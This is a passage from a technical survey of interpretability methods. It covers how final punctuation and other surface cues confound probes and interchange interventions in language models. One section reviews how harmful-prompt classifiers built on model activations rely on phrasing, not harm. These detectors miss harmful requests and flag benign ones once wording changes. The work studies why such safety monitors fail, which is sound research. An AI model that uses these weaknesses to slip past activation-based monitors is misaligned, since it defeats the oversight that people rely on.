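The AdvBench and Alpaca prompts therefore differ in more than punctuation. A prompt that ends in a period is complete, but one that stops at a word may not be, since "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" could continue with "disposal robot". The vector at the period can include sentence-boundary information, while the vector at "bomb" may partly reflect the model's prediction of the next token. A probe could separate the two groups by this difference alone.

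LLaMA-2-7B has very large activations at the first period of a text, which would make this confound worse. If most harmless prompts end with their first period and the harmful prompts end in ordinary words, the difference between the class means will lie almost entirely along the few coordinates with large values, so a mass-mean probe would mostly detect periods.

The same problem can arise when both classes consist of complete sentences. Suppose researchers compare direct questions with indirect ones. They take the model's vector for "What did she eat?" at the question mark, but for "I know what she ate yesterday" they take it at "ate", because the wh-clause is missing its object there. The first vector comes from a punctuation mark after a whole sentence, and the second from a verb with more text to follow. High probe accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of how the model represents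 the two constructions.

Cutting texts to a fixed length, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their reviews, can produce the mismatch by accident. If negative reviews were longer on average, more of them would be cut off mid-sentence, and a sentiment probe could gain some accuracy by detecting unfinished sentences. Whether this happened in their data is unknown.

Another of Llorente-Saguer's experiments shows how much the reading position matters. It compared two probes on the same prompts and layers in four instruction-tuned models. One probe read the last token after the chat template, the standard text that chat models expect around a user's message. The other used max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens of the prompt. Both probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.99, but their directions were about 73° apart (a cosine similarity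 of 0.29).

Deleting the last-token direction from the vectors lowered AUROC at the last token by 0.19 to 0.40, even after Llorente-Saguer trained a new probe on what remained. AUROC changed by at most 0.02 under max-pooling. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how the vectors are extracted, which is not necessarily the feature the model uses. If the direction depends this much on position when both classes share the same position, a comparison between classes with different positions is very hard to interpret.

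### Probes that follow the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more generally whether such probes detect harm. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on last-layer activations at the last token in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. Probes trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions correctly labelled 89% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but only 0% to 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 15.2% of those in AdvBench.

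Since HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, an accuracy near 0% means that the probes classified nearly every prompt as harmless. This resembles the two-coordinate example, where a probe labels everything negative once the question marks are gone. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench consists of instructions without final punctuation. A probe that had learned to associate question marks with harm would fail in this way, but so would one that had learned to associate harm with words such as "how" and "what".

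Wang and colleagues also found that probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval already reached 94.2% to 97.9% accuracy at the first layer on new prompts from those datasets. At this depth the model has done at most one round of attention, so the last token's vector still depends heavily on which token it is. The last token alone may therefore be enough to predict most of the labels. Wang and colleagues use the result to show that probes at every depth generalise badly, and they do not examine which tokens the prompts end in.

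In the main experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace dangerous words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while preserving the grammar, length and number of words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original data correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless, and the rest as harmful.

They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the wording and structure. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. A probe that detected harm would have classified both the cleaned and the paraphrased prompts as harmless, so these probes evidently relied largely on phrasing.

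These results do not establish that punctuation was responsible. The cleaning instructions do not mention end marks, but a request to preserve structure probably left them unchanged. The paraphrases changed many things and may have added periods to prompts that had none. If they did, a probe that relied only on the missing period would produce both results, but so would a probe that relied on openings such as "Write a tutorial on how to". Changing only the end marks would have distinguished between these two explanations.

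Punctuation is very likely not the only cue. Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, and its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%. Their word-counting software ignores punctuation by default, so unless they changed that setting, the classifier could tell most of the datasets apart by vocabulary alone. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". When several cues each nearly determine the label, a probe can rely on any mixture of them, so removing one may have little effect.

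The models had information about harm available, since they answered correctly in 96.5% to 100% of cases when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Logistic regression and a small neural network also fell to between 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts, so the failure was not specific to the support vector machine. As in the two-coordinate example, the probes learned an easier feature that was present in the training data.

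These failures seem to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's results, in which probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca transferred well to HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with an AUROC of at least 0.941 in every model. One possible reason is that Llorente-Saguer removed the end marks. Another is that AdvBench resembles HarmBench more closely than ForbiddenQuestions does. The studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy, which depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC. Some of their probes might still have ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, even if all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

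### Sentence types in RoBERTa

Researchers sometimes suspect that the final punctuation mark caused a result, then find that it explains only part of it. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, studied how representations in RoBERTa, a bidirectional model, change as a sentence grows. They ran the model on the first word, then on the first two words, and so on, and recorded how far a given token's vector moved at each step. One token they tracked was CLS, a special token that RoBERTa places before every text and whose vector can draw on all the words after it.

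For one exploratory analysis, Storer and Zimmerman collected statements, questions, commands and exclamations that all contained a form of the verb "run". The CLS vectors grouped largely by sentence type. For statements and commands, the vector made an extreme jump toward its final group at the last step, when the end of the sentence arrived. They suspect that the punctuation mark caused the jump, and that without it the sentences might have grouped more by the meaning of "run".

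A clustering method that was not given the sentence types found three groups instead of four. Commands and questions separated well, but statements and exclamations often overlapped, even though they normally end in different marks. Commands also separated from statements, even though both often end in a period. Storer and Zimmerman were surprised that punctuation did not seem to determine the groups entirely. Something besides the final mark must have contributed, perhaps word order, since commands usually start with a verb and questions with a question word or an auxiliary.

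Storer and Zimmerman did not repeat the analysis without punctuation, so it cannot show how much the final mark contributed. They had also chosen their measure of movement by testing four options on classifying sentence types. If end marks helped with that task, the choice would have favored a measure sensitive to them.

The CLS token is at the start of the text, as far from the final punctuation mark as possible, yet adding the mark still seems to have changed its representation. Probing an earlier token therefore doesn't avoid the mark's influence in a bidirectional model.

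### The same mark with a different summary

Adding the same text after every prompt can make all inputs end in the same token, so that the token's identity no longer separates the classes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does this in its study of malicious prompts, where the main added text is 29 tokens long and the probe normally reads its last token. Chat templates have a similar effect. But attention can carry information about the prompt's original end mark into the added text. If harmful and harmless prompts had different end marks, that difference may still be present in the activation the probe reads.

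Other correlates are unrelated to punctuation. For example, a set of statements about cities may all end in a period, but "Paris is in France." is true and probable, while "Paris is in Canada." is false and improbable. The two-coordinate example applies again with a new meaning for the second entry. The first entry is +1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and the second is +3 if the city and country belong together and -3 if they do not.

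For simple statements the two entries always have the same sign, so the vectors are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$ and the mass-mean direction is $(2, 6)$, as before. Adding "not" gives the entries opposite signs. "Paris is not in Canada." is true, but the city and country do not belong together, so its vector is $(1, -3)$. "Paris is not in France." has the vector $(-1, 3)$. A probe trained on the simple statements gets all the negated ones wrong, even though every sentence ends in a period.

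Negation can also be a confound. If most of the false statements in a dataset contain "not", a probe can score well by detecting that word in the summary. Probability is a similar confound in studies of grammar, because ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones. As with punctuation, the general remedy is to choose sentences in which the property being studied and its correlate vary independently.

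Ding and Zhang's study of cause and effect gives a real example of a confound in the summary. They acknowledge that the label their probe predicted with near-perfect accuracy was "partly confounded with question format", so the probe might have responded in part to how a question was put.

The identity of the last token is very unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. On the ordinary questions used to train the probe, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was 50% at the embedding, before any attention, and 98.8% four layers later. We would expect chance accuracy at the embedding if the last token revealed nothing about the answer, so almost everything the probe detected must have come from earlier words. By contrast, the harmful-prompt probes of Wang and colleagues were already at least 94% accurate at the first layer.

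To deal with the question format, Ding and Zhang wrote six controlled families of prompts. In some, one thing directly causes another. In others, a third factor causes both, the two only occur together, or the text uses the word "cause" when the evidence points against it. Two families have the same observed frequencies and differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. With 24 prompts per family, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B classified every prompt correctly. Ding and Zhang use this result as their main evidence instead of the original probe result.

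The controls also have limits. When Ding and Zhang trained the probe without the two matched families and then tested it on them, accuracy on the family with a direct cause fell to 0.083 (2 of 24), although the model still answered every question correctly. A result this far below 50% is unlikely to be noise. It suggests that the probe relied on a feature that predicted the correct answer in the training families but the wrong answer in this one, as the final punctuation mark does in mismatched sentences. Holding out three other families caused no such failure in Mistral-7B, so the problem depends on which families the probe is trained on.

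Ding and Zhang also used five versions of the questions: the original, a short version, a passive version, a Chinese translation and an indirect version. Probes trained and tested on the same version, with separate questions for training and testing, were at least 95% accurate. When they trained a probe on one version and tested it on another, the mean accuracy was 67.2%. The results ranged from 95.6% (trained on the original, tested on the short version) to 45.0% (trained on the indirect version, tested on the Chinese one), with several others at or near chance. In many cases, then, the direction the probe learned was specific to the wording.

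Some of what the probe learned carried over to different material. At layer 24, a probe trained on the original dataset reached 84.4% and 91.3% accuracy on two parts of another set of causal questions, which uses invented words in place of real things. Ding and Zhang picked that layer after seeing the transfer results. At layer 16, which they used elsewhere in the study, the probe reached 50.6% and 60.6%, even though its accuracy on the original dataset was higher than at layer 24.

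## How the final punctuation mark can mislead an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention is still subject to the punctuation confound because it replaces the whole vector. If we copy the vector at a question mark into the run on a statement, we transfer the mark's identity, the sentence-boundary information and the summary of the sentence together, so we cannot tell which of them changed the output.

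### Three donors for one base

The two coordinates used earlier for probes can also serve as an example here. The first represents the property, wh-structure (+1 or -1), and the second represents the end mark (+3 for a question mark, -3 for a period). Suppose a toy model uses the vector at the end mark to choose what to write next. The model answers a question if the second coordinate is positive and continues a story if that coordinate is negative. The first coordinate has no effect.

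The base is "She ate the cake.", with the vector $(-1, -3)$, so the model continues the story. A researcher who suspects that wh-structure makes the model answer could try three donors:

| Donor | Vector after the swap | Prediction if wh-structure decides | What the toy model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did she eat?" | (1, 3) | answers | answers |
| "Did she eat the cake?" | (-1, 3) | continues the story | answers |
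| "I know what she ate." | (1, -3) | answers | continues the story |

With only the first donor, IIA would be 100% for the wh-structure hypothesis, even though it is false. Adding a thousand pairs with other nouns and verbs would not lower it, as long as every donor with wh-structure ends in a question mark. With equal numbers of all three donors, IIA falls to 33% for the wh-structure hypothesis and is 100% for the hypothesis that the end mark determines the output.

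Recording only which of two outputs the model gives can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that the model answers when the sum of the two coordinates is positive. The sum is -4 for the base and 4, 2 and -2 for the three donors, so the model makes the same choices as before. But wh-structure now raises the sum by 2 and the question mark by 6. A researcher who tried only "I know what she ate." would see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that wh-structure has no influence. A continuous measure, such as a logit difference, would show the small effect of wh-structure.

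### When the swapped token produces the answer

The toy model writes its next word from the vector at the end mark, as real causal models do when a prompt stops there. This causes a problem that has nothing to do with punctuation. After the last layer $L$, the model computes the scores for the next token from the final position $t$ alone:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\!\left(h_t^{(L)}\right),$$

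where Norm is a final rescaling and $W_U$ is a matrix that turns the vector into one score per possible token. If researchers swap $h_t^{(L)}$, the output is exactly the donor's output, whatever the token is. For example, they could run "The capital of France is" and copy in the last-layer vector at "is" from "The capital of Italy is". The model would write "Rome", but nobody would conclude that language models store geography at the word "is".

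IIA at this point is just the share of donors for which the model gives the predicted answer in an ordinary run. The result of a swap a few layers earlier is less certain, because attention can still bring in information from the base's other tokens. But once the last token has collected most of the information needed for the answer, a swap there will usually produce the donor's answer. Marks and Tegmark's swaps at the period avoided this problem because more text followed the period in their prompts.

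A swap after the last layer at any earlier token cannot change the answer, because no attention remains to carry information to the final position. IIA there measures how often the model's unaltered answer happens to match the prediction. This rate can be well above zero, and it serves as a baseline that requires no extra experiment.

### Directions learned from confounded pairs

The final punctuation mark can also mislead an intervention that replaces only one component of the vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses optimisation to find the direction $a$ for such a replacement. It keeps the language model fixed, carries out the intervention on many training pairs and adjusts $a$ until the model's outputs match the predicted ones as closely as possible. The training signal doesn't define the property, so DAS will use any difference between base and donor that improves this match.

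For the base "She ate the cake." and the donor "What did she eat?", the difference between the vectors is $(2, 6)$. Replacing the component along $a = (a_1, a_2)$, a direction of length one, gives

$$(-1, -3) + (2a_1 + 6a_2)\,(a_1, a_2).$$

If the second coordinate determines the model's decision, the direction that raises it most is about $(0.16, 0.99)$, which is almost entirely the end-mark direction. A researcher would be wrong to call it "the wh-direction" because all the donors were wh-questions.

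The result is worse for a model that decides by the first coordinate and ignores end marks. The best direction is then about $(0.81, 0.58)$, not $(1, 0)$. The end marks create a large difference between base and donor, and swapping along a tilted direction turns part of it into a change in the first coordinate. With this direction and the donor "Did she eat the cake?", the first coordinate rises from -1 to about 1.85, so the model answers even though the donor has no wh-structure. Swapping the whole vector would have kept the first coordinate at -1 and correctly left the model's behavior unchanged.

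This calculation assumes that training keeps rewarding a larger change, which is roughly what the usual loss function does. The false effect disappears if both sentences in every training pair end in the same mark, because the difference is then $(2, 0)$ and the best direction is $(1, 0)$.

Boguraev and colleagues intervened only on words before the end mark. For each construction, they trained a direction at each position and layer, using 200 sentences and their counterparts, and then tested it on other constructions. The end mark can still confound their results through the model's output. In five of their seven constructions, success means the model predicts a period or a question mark in place of a word such as "him". A direction that encodes "the sentence can end here" could therefore be mistaken for one that encodes a missing object.

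One control had the same output labels. A period can follow "ran", while "liked" needs an object, and neither sentence contains a fronted question word. Directions learned from wh-questions and similar sentences had significantly less effect on this control at every position in the single-clause sentences. These directions also had less effect on a second control, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are".

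The comparison at the verb is the most informative. Before the verb, the two sentences of the period control differ only in irrelevant words, so no donor there carries information about whether a period can follow, and either explanation predicts a weak effect. At the verb, "ran" and "liked" do differ in whether a period can follow, but the directions still transferred less. The directions also transferred to sentences such as "Who the man liked was ...", where the predicted word is "was", which is further evidence that they don't only make a period more likely.

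*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) used the same templates with a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. For a wh-question, a successful intervention shifts the next-token prediction from "him" to a question mark. Desai and Nair interpret their results as evidence that representations shared between wh-questions and sentences such as "The author, the teacher liked" may develop from limited data. Both constructions let the sentence end after the verb, so a control like the one with "ran" is just as important here.

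### Zeroing punctuation in a reasoning task

The studies most directly about interchange interventions on sentence-final punctuation use RuleTaker, a dataset of small logic problems. Each problem gives facts and rules and ends in a question, for example "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is True, False or Unknown. *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on this task gathers crucial information about rules and sentences at the periods.

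Chauhan and colleagues then extended the work to DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and a Gemma model (2 billion). Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 answered 27% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek 44% and Gemma 45%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 96%, 93% and 96%. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights in the other two models, so differences between the models could come partly from the training method.

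They tested end marks in two ways, at one layer at a time:

- For necessity, they set the vectors at all periods and the question mark to zero and left the other tokens alone. If accuracy collapses, the end marks are necessary at that layer.
- For sufficiency, they kept the end marks and set every other vector to zero. If accuracy stays high, the end marks are sufficient.

In GPT-2, end marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers. In DeepSeek this held only in the first of 24 layers, and in Gemma it held in none.

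In GPT-2's last five layers, numbered 7 to 11, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient. The prompt consists of the text, the word "Question:" and the question, so the question mark appears to be the prompt's last token. The paper does not state where the researchers read the answer, but a GPT-2 model normally produces it at the last token. If the researchers read it there, the result at layer 11 follows from the design, because keeping the question mark's vector preserves the output exactly and zeroing it makes the output the same for every problem.

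The result at layers 7 to 10 is not automatic, but it is unsurprising. It would mean that GPT-2 has collected nearly all the information for its answer by layer 7. A prompt ending in "Answer" or "please" might well give the same result at that word. The results at the five layers are therefore weak evidence that punctuation has a special role.

The results for the other models are harder to explain. DeepSeek's end marks were sufficient in the last layer but necessary only in the first, and Gemma's were sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 without being necessary there. This combination should not occur after a model's final layer, where keeping the end marks preserves the answer and zeroing them destroys it if the model answers at an end mark, and neither happens if it answers elsewhere. The tests may have stopped before the final layer. The paper gives DeepSeek 24 layers in one place and 22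 in another, and its Gemma plots end near layer 17, although the model it names, Gemma-2 2B, has 26.

The reading position does not fully explain the GPT-2 results either, because zeroing only the periods lowered accuracy in layers 0 to 4, and no period is the last token. This is consistent with periods holding information that later tokens still depend on. But a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives, so it may disrupt the computation regardless of what the original vector contained.

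Another GPT-2 result suggests that such disruption matters. At layer 7, zeroing only the question mark gave low accuracy, but zeroing it together with every word, so that only the periods remained, gave high accuracy. If losing the question mark's content caused the failure, removing more information should not help. The researchers suggest that information moves from the periods to the question mark at this layer. The words may also interfere with that transfer once the question mark is zeroed, which would make the question mark look more necessary than it is.

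Chauhan and colleagues found a similar pattern at layer 4 and tested it directly. They set the periods to zero, left the question mark intact, and kept one in 15, one in five, one in two or four in five of the remaining tokens. Accuracy fell as they kept more tokens. They describe the other tokens as "diluting" the question mark.

They ran the necessity and sufficiency tests only on punctuation and leave other tokens to future work. Zeroing an equal number of words such as "is" or "the" would show whether periods matter more than ordinary tokens. Moving the answer to a word after the question mark would separate the effect of punctuation from that of the last position. Replacing each vector with the average for its token type, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas, would be a milder intervention than zeroing it.

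### Swapping the first period

The swaps at the first period are better evidence. As in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the period ends a short statement in both the base and the donor, so a change in the answer has to come from the summary. The swapped token is also far from the end of the prompt, which rules out late-layer transplantation.

In DeepSeek, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was just above 20% in the first layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then returned to 20%. In GPT-2 it also peaked at layer 4, and Gemma showed almost no response. When the researchers swapped the words of the first sentence without its period, IIA started high and then fell sharply, around layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This suggests that information about the sentence moves from the words to the period around that layer. Swapping the second sentence and its period gave a similar pattern.

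DeepSeek's 20% is probably a baseline rather than a weak effect. IIA stayed at about 20% even in the late layers, where little or no attention remains to carry information from the first period to the answer. If 20% is the baseline, the effect of the swap at layer 4 is about 40 percentage points.

Another experiment shows why this baseline matters. The researchers swapped the last word of rules such as "All blue things are nice." IIA never fell below about 40% in any model, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it was constant across layers. They interpret this to mean that the models return to the word in every layer. But in GPT-2's last layer, a swap at this word cannot affect an answer given later in the prompt, so the 40% must come from answers that matched the prediction without the swap. The same calculation gives a baseline of about 5% for "if ... then" rules in GPT-2, so IIA values from different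 sets of questions are not directly comparable.

A swap can also count as a success because it damages the model's information about the base. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is True for the base and Unknown for the donor. Any operation that erases the base's facts could produce Unknown, even if it transfers nothing. A change from Unknown to True is stronger evidence of transfer, because the swap has to supply a specific fact. The dataset includes both kinds of change, and separate IIA figures for each would show how much of the peak reflects transfer.

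*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, adds swaps in texts where a newline or the token "END" replaces the first period. This comparison is useful because it keeps the sentence boundary but changes the token that marks it. The paper plots the results but doesn't discuss what they imply for periods. A full control would also need a token inside a sentence, where there is no boundary.

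Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 depends more on periods because it can process only short texts, which might force it to compress information early. They say DeepSeek has a shorter text limit than Gemma, which would match the order of the effects, but their table lists 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They compare only three models, which also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning method, so the cause remains open.

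### Editing one word inside a period's vector

Swapping a whole period vector may transfer almost the entire sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from the period's vector alone, using seven models that included Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and the older GPT-2-XL. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", the decoder reproduced every word in the right order in all test sentences, at each of the five layers tried in each model. Accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for more complicated sentences.

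They then approximated the vector with a formula. Each word has a vector $f$, and each position or grammatical function, called a role, has a vector $r$. The product $f \otimes r$, a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$, represents a word in its role. The formula adds up these tables for all the words and converts the total into a vector of the right size:

$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b.$$

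The researchers trained $f$, $r$, $W$ and $b$ to match the models' actual period vectors. To replace one word while keeping its role, they computed

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r).$$

This edit changes one word in the summary and is designed to leave the rest of the vector unchanged, including the identity of the period and the other words. Swapping in a complete donor vector can change those too, unless the donor sentence differs from the base in only that word.

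The experiment included 1,000 edits in each of two settings. In lists of five nouns, each edit replaced a random noun. In two-clause sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker visited the senator.", each edit replaced a random subject or object. The decoder then produced the intended new text from the edited vectors nearly as often as it reproduced the original text from unedited ones. The edits therefore changed the stored sentence. However, the decoder was a new network trained for this purpose, so its success does not show that the language models themselves use the period's content.

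In a further experiment, the researchers tested the language model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and sentence transformations. They edited every token whose vector should contain the changed information, in all layers. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Replacing a number in a sum worked 97.8% of the time, and moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time.

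They then edited only the changed word's own token and left its traces in later tokens unchanged. Replacing a word still worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to another role worked much less often. So for word replacement on these tasks, the traces in later tokens, including any period, had little influence on the answer. A decoder can therefore recover words from a period even when the model mostly uses the words' own tokens.

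For the more complicated sentences, roles based on word order matched the period vectors much better than roles based on grammatical function, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. A researcher who swaps such a vector and sees a change in grammatical behaviour may have transferred an ordered list of words, from which later layers compute the grammar.

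### Choosing donors that separate the explanations

Different donors change different parts of the vector, so a comparison between them can narrow down the cause. For the base "She ate the cake.", useful donors include:

| Donor, read at its last token | Main difference from the base |
|---|---|
| "He read the book." | different words, same mark and type of sentence |
| "I know what she ate." | wh-structure, same mark |
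| "Did she eat the cake." | word order of a question, same mark |
| "Did she eat the cake?" | word order of a question and a question mark |
| "What did she eat?" | wh-structure, word order of a question and a question mark |

Inserting a vector from "He read the book." measures how much the output changes when researchers insert any new vector of the same kind. If this vector makes the model answer a question as often as one from "What did she eat?" does, neither wh-structure nor the question mark explains the change. A large difference between the effects of "Did she eat the cake?" and "Did she eat the cake." would suggest that the mark causes the change, though a question with a period is unusual and the model may process it differently.

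Researchers can separate a period's identity from its role as a sentence boundary by taking the donor vector from the period in "Dr." This keeps the token the same but removes the sentence ending. The summary of the preceding text also changes, so they should compare the result with what happens when the donor is a sentence-final period from an unrelated text.

To help isolate the summary, researchers can use a donor vector averaged over the question marks of many yes-or-no questions. Averaging keeps what these marks have in common and largely cancels information about individual words. If the averaged vector makes the model answer as often as the vector from "What did she eat?" does, wh-structure adds little to the effect.

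Researchers should also run the swaps in both directions, because an intervention that works in only one direction may be damaging the base's information instead of transferring the donor's. In the toy model, putting the vector from "She ate the cake." into the run on "What did she eat?" makes the model continue a story. The vector from "I know what she ate." has the same effect, even though that sentence contains wh-structure, as the question does.

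In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) avoid the end mark by swapping the vector at the main verb. Their sentences are all questions, such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", where the main verbs are "see" and "think". They measure how the swap affects two distances between later representations, one from "what" to the pronoun "he" or "him" and the other from that pronoun to the last verb. Their theory of clause structure predicts that the swap will move these distances in opposite directions, which it did in 8 of 13 models. General damage to the computation could easily change both distances, but would be less likely to move them in opposite directions in so many models.

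Swapping verbs also has an identity problem, because "see" and "think" differ in meaning as well as in the clauses they take. A control for this is to swap "think" for "believe", which changes the verb but keeps the type of clause. If that swap changes the two distances as much as swapping "think" for "see" does, the effect comes from the verb's identity rather than clause structure.

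## Designing sentences that separate punctuation from the property studied

Extra donors and baselines help researchers interpret results from confounded sentences. Researchers can often avoid the problem altogether by writing sentences whose end marks do not predict the property. For the comparison of wh-questions with statements, there are five ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest:

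1. Strip the end marks: "What did she eat" and "She ate the cake".
2. Give every sentence the same mark: "What did she eat." and "She ate the cake."
3. Turn the direct question into an embedded one, which sits inside a larger sentence: "I know what she ate." and "I know that she ate it."
4. Add words after the critical region: "I know what she ate yesterday." and "I know that she ate it yesterday."
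5. Cross the property with the mark, so that sentences with and without wh-structure end equally often in a period and in a question mark.

### Stripped and uniform marks

Stripping the final punctuation mark is the simplest method, and Llorente-Saguer used it on the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. In a bidirectional model, stripping removes the mark's influence on the representation of every word in the sentence. In a causal model, those representations don't depend on the mark because it comes after them, so for a probe on the last token of a raw sentence, stripping is equivalent to reading one token earlier. Stripping has a larger effect if other text, such as a chat template, follows the sentence.

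Stripping the final punctuation also leaves the two classes with different last words, here "eat" and "cake". Ending every sentence with the same mark fixes this, since the last token is then identical in both classes and follows a complete sentence.

Neither method removes information about sentence type, because English word order reveals a question before the question mark appears. The words "What did she" are already strong evidence of a question. *UCxn* (2024), a project that labels grammatical constructions in collections of parsed sentences, used question marks, wh-words and, in languages where it matters, word order to find questions.

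Wording can reveal the type of a question even when the punctuation is the same. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) compared yes-or-no questions with wh-questions, both of which normally end in a question mark. On English questions, a linear classifier that used only weighted counts of word pieces was 83.6% accurate, while a small neural network probe trained on a multilingual model's averaged vectors was 97.3% accurate. Only the difference of about 14 points suggests that the vectors contain more than the counts do, and part of it could come from word order. In Arabic, which has an explicit particle for yes-or-no questions, the best classifier based on counts was more accurate (97.4%) than the probe (85.7%).

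A common objection is that missing or uniform punctuation makes text unnatural, so the model may not process it normally. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They altered the form of true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation and unusual word order, and trained new probes on the final token of the statements in each altered set. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. AUROC fell as the alterations raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model.

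Their alterations were much harsher than removing one period, and they acknowledge that punctuation noise is unlikely in ordinary use. Missing end marks, by contrast, are common in headlines and chat messages. Noise can also change which token comes last, which might lower a probe's accuracy even if the model still represents truth equally well. If stripping end marks makes both classes equally unusual, it may lower accuracy, but it cannot explain why a probe still separates them, so a probe's failure on stripped sentences is harder to interpret than its success.

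The objection has more force when one class becomes stranger than the other. "She ate the cake." is ordinary, but "What did she eat." is not. The period is more surprising after the question, and a probe could detect that surprise instead of the structure. Researchers can check for this by computing the surprisal of the mark,

$$-\log P(\text{mark} \mid \text{preceding words}),$$

and comparing its average in the two classes. A large difference means that the uniform mark has introduced a new confound.

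### Embedded questions

"I know what she ate." contains a fronted wh-word and a gap where the object of "ate" would normally be. But the whole sentence is a statement, so it ends naturally in a period and has no "did". Embedding the question therefore removes the question mark, the word order of a direct question and the difference in sentence type.

The main verb has to accept both declarative clauses and embedded questions. "Know" accepts both, but "believe" does not take an embedded question. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025), which tests models on such pairs, excluded seven sets of sentences, including one with "believed", because the versions with a wh-word would have been ungrammatical. "Wonder" takes embedded questions but not declarative clauses, so Boguraev and colleagues contrasted "I wonder who the man liked" with "I wonder if the man liked".

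Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) carried out such a conversion on a larger scale in *Causal Drawbridges*. They studied gaps in the second of two verb phrases joined by "and". Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call a structure that blocks a gap an island. Their material came from an earlier study in which 442 people rated direct questions containing 46 such combinations of verb phrases.

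Boguraev and Mahowald turned one of these questions, "What did she bake cookies and win?", into "I know what she baked cookies and won" and paired it with "I know that she baked cookies and won", which still needs an object. They converted the questions because minimal pairs are difficult to build from direct questions. This also removed the question mark, though they weren't trying to control for punctuation.

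The end mark is still an output, as in the study by Boguraev and colleagues. After the last verb, the model predicts a period if it expects a gap, or a word such as "the" if it expects an object, so they dropped items with more words after the gap. They also dropped items with wh-words other than "what", which left 33 combinations.

Boguraev and Mahowald used distributed alignment search in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B to learn one direction at each position and layer, separately for the layer's output, the output of its attention heads and the activations inside its feed-forward part. They trained the directions on simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then applied them to the sentences with two verb phrases. The directions worked better in sentences where the model more strongly predicted a gap. They conclude that the models handle acceptable cases with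 the same mechanism as ordinary embedded questions, and that islands block this mechanism to varying degrees.

As a control, they also trained a direction for each site on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and subtracted its effect. This guards against directions that work only because the two labels are easy to separate. It would not rule out a direction that encodes "the sentence can end here", because only the correct labels match the period with the sentences that can end.

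In a further experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions that make a model treat an island as acceptable. The donor was a sentence like "I saw what she looked down and saw" and the base was one like "I saw what she baked cookies and won". Both contain "what", so the presence of a wh-word cannot explain the effect. The directions also worked on combinations held out of training. But the verb phrases differ in other ways. A simple classifier that used general-purpose word vectors for the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 combinations into acceptable and unacceptable. They therefore say that they cannot rule out surface correlates such as transitivity (whether a verb takes an object).

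The conversion may also have changed how people would judge the sentences. It put the verbs in the past tense, which, according to the paper, could affect which objects they take. The human ratings are for the direct questions, not the embedded versions. Across 25 models, the correlation between these ratings and how strongly the models predicted a gap in the embedded versions ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the ratings seem to carry over reasonably well.

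### Words after the critical region

Embedding a question in a statement does not by itself separate the effect of a gap from the effect of the period. After "I know what she ate", a causal model cannot yet determine whether the object of "ate" is missing, because the sentence could continue "it with". In "I know what she ate." the period is the first token that shows the object is missing. This makes it both the end mark and the critical region, so a change in its vector could reflect either the gap or the end of the sentence.

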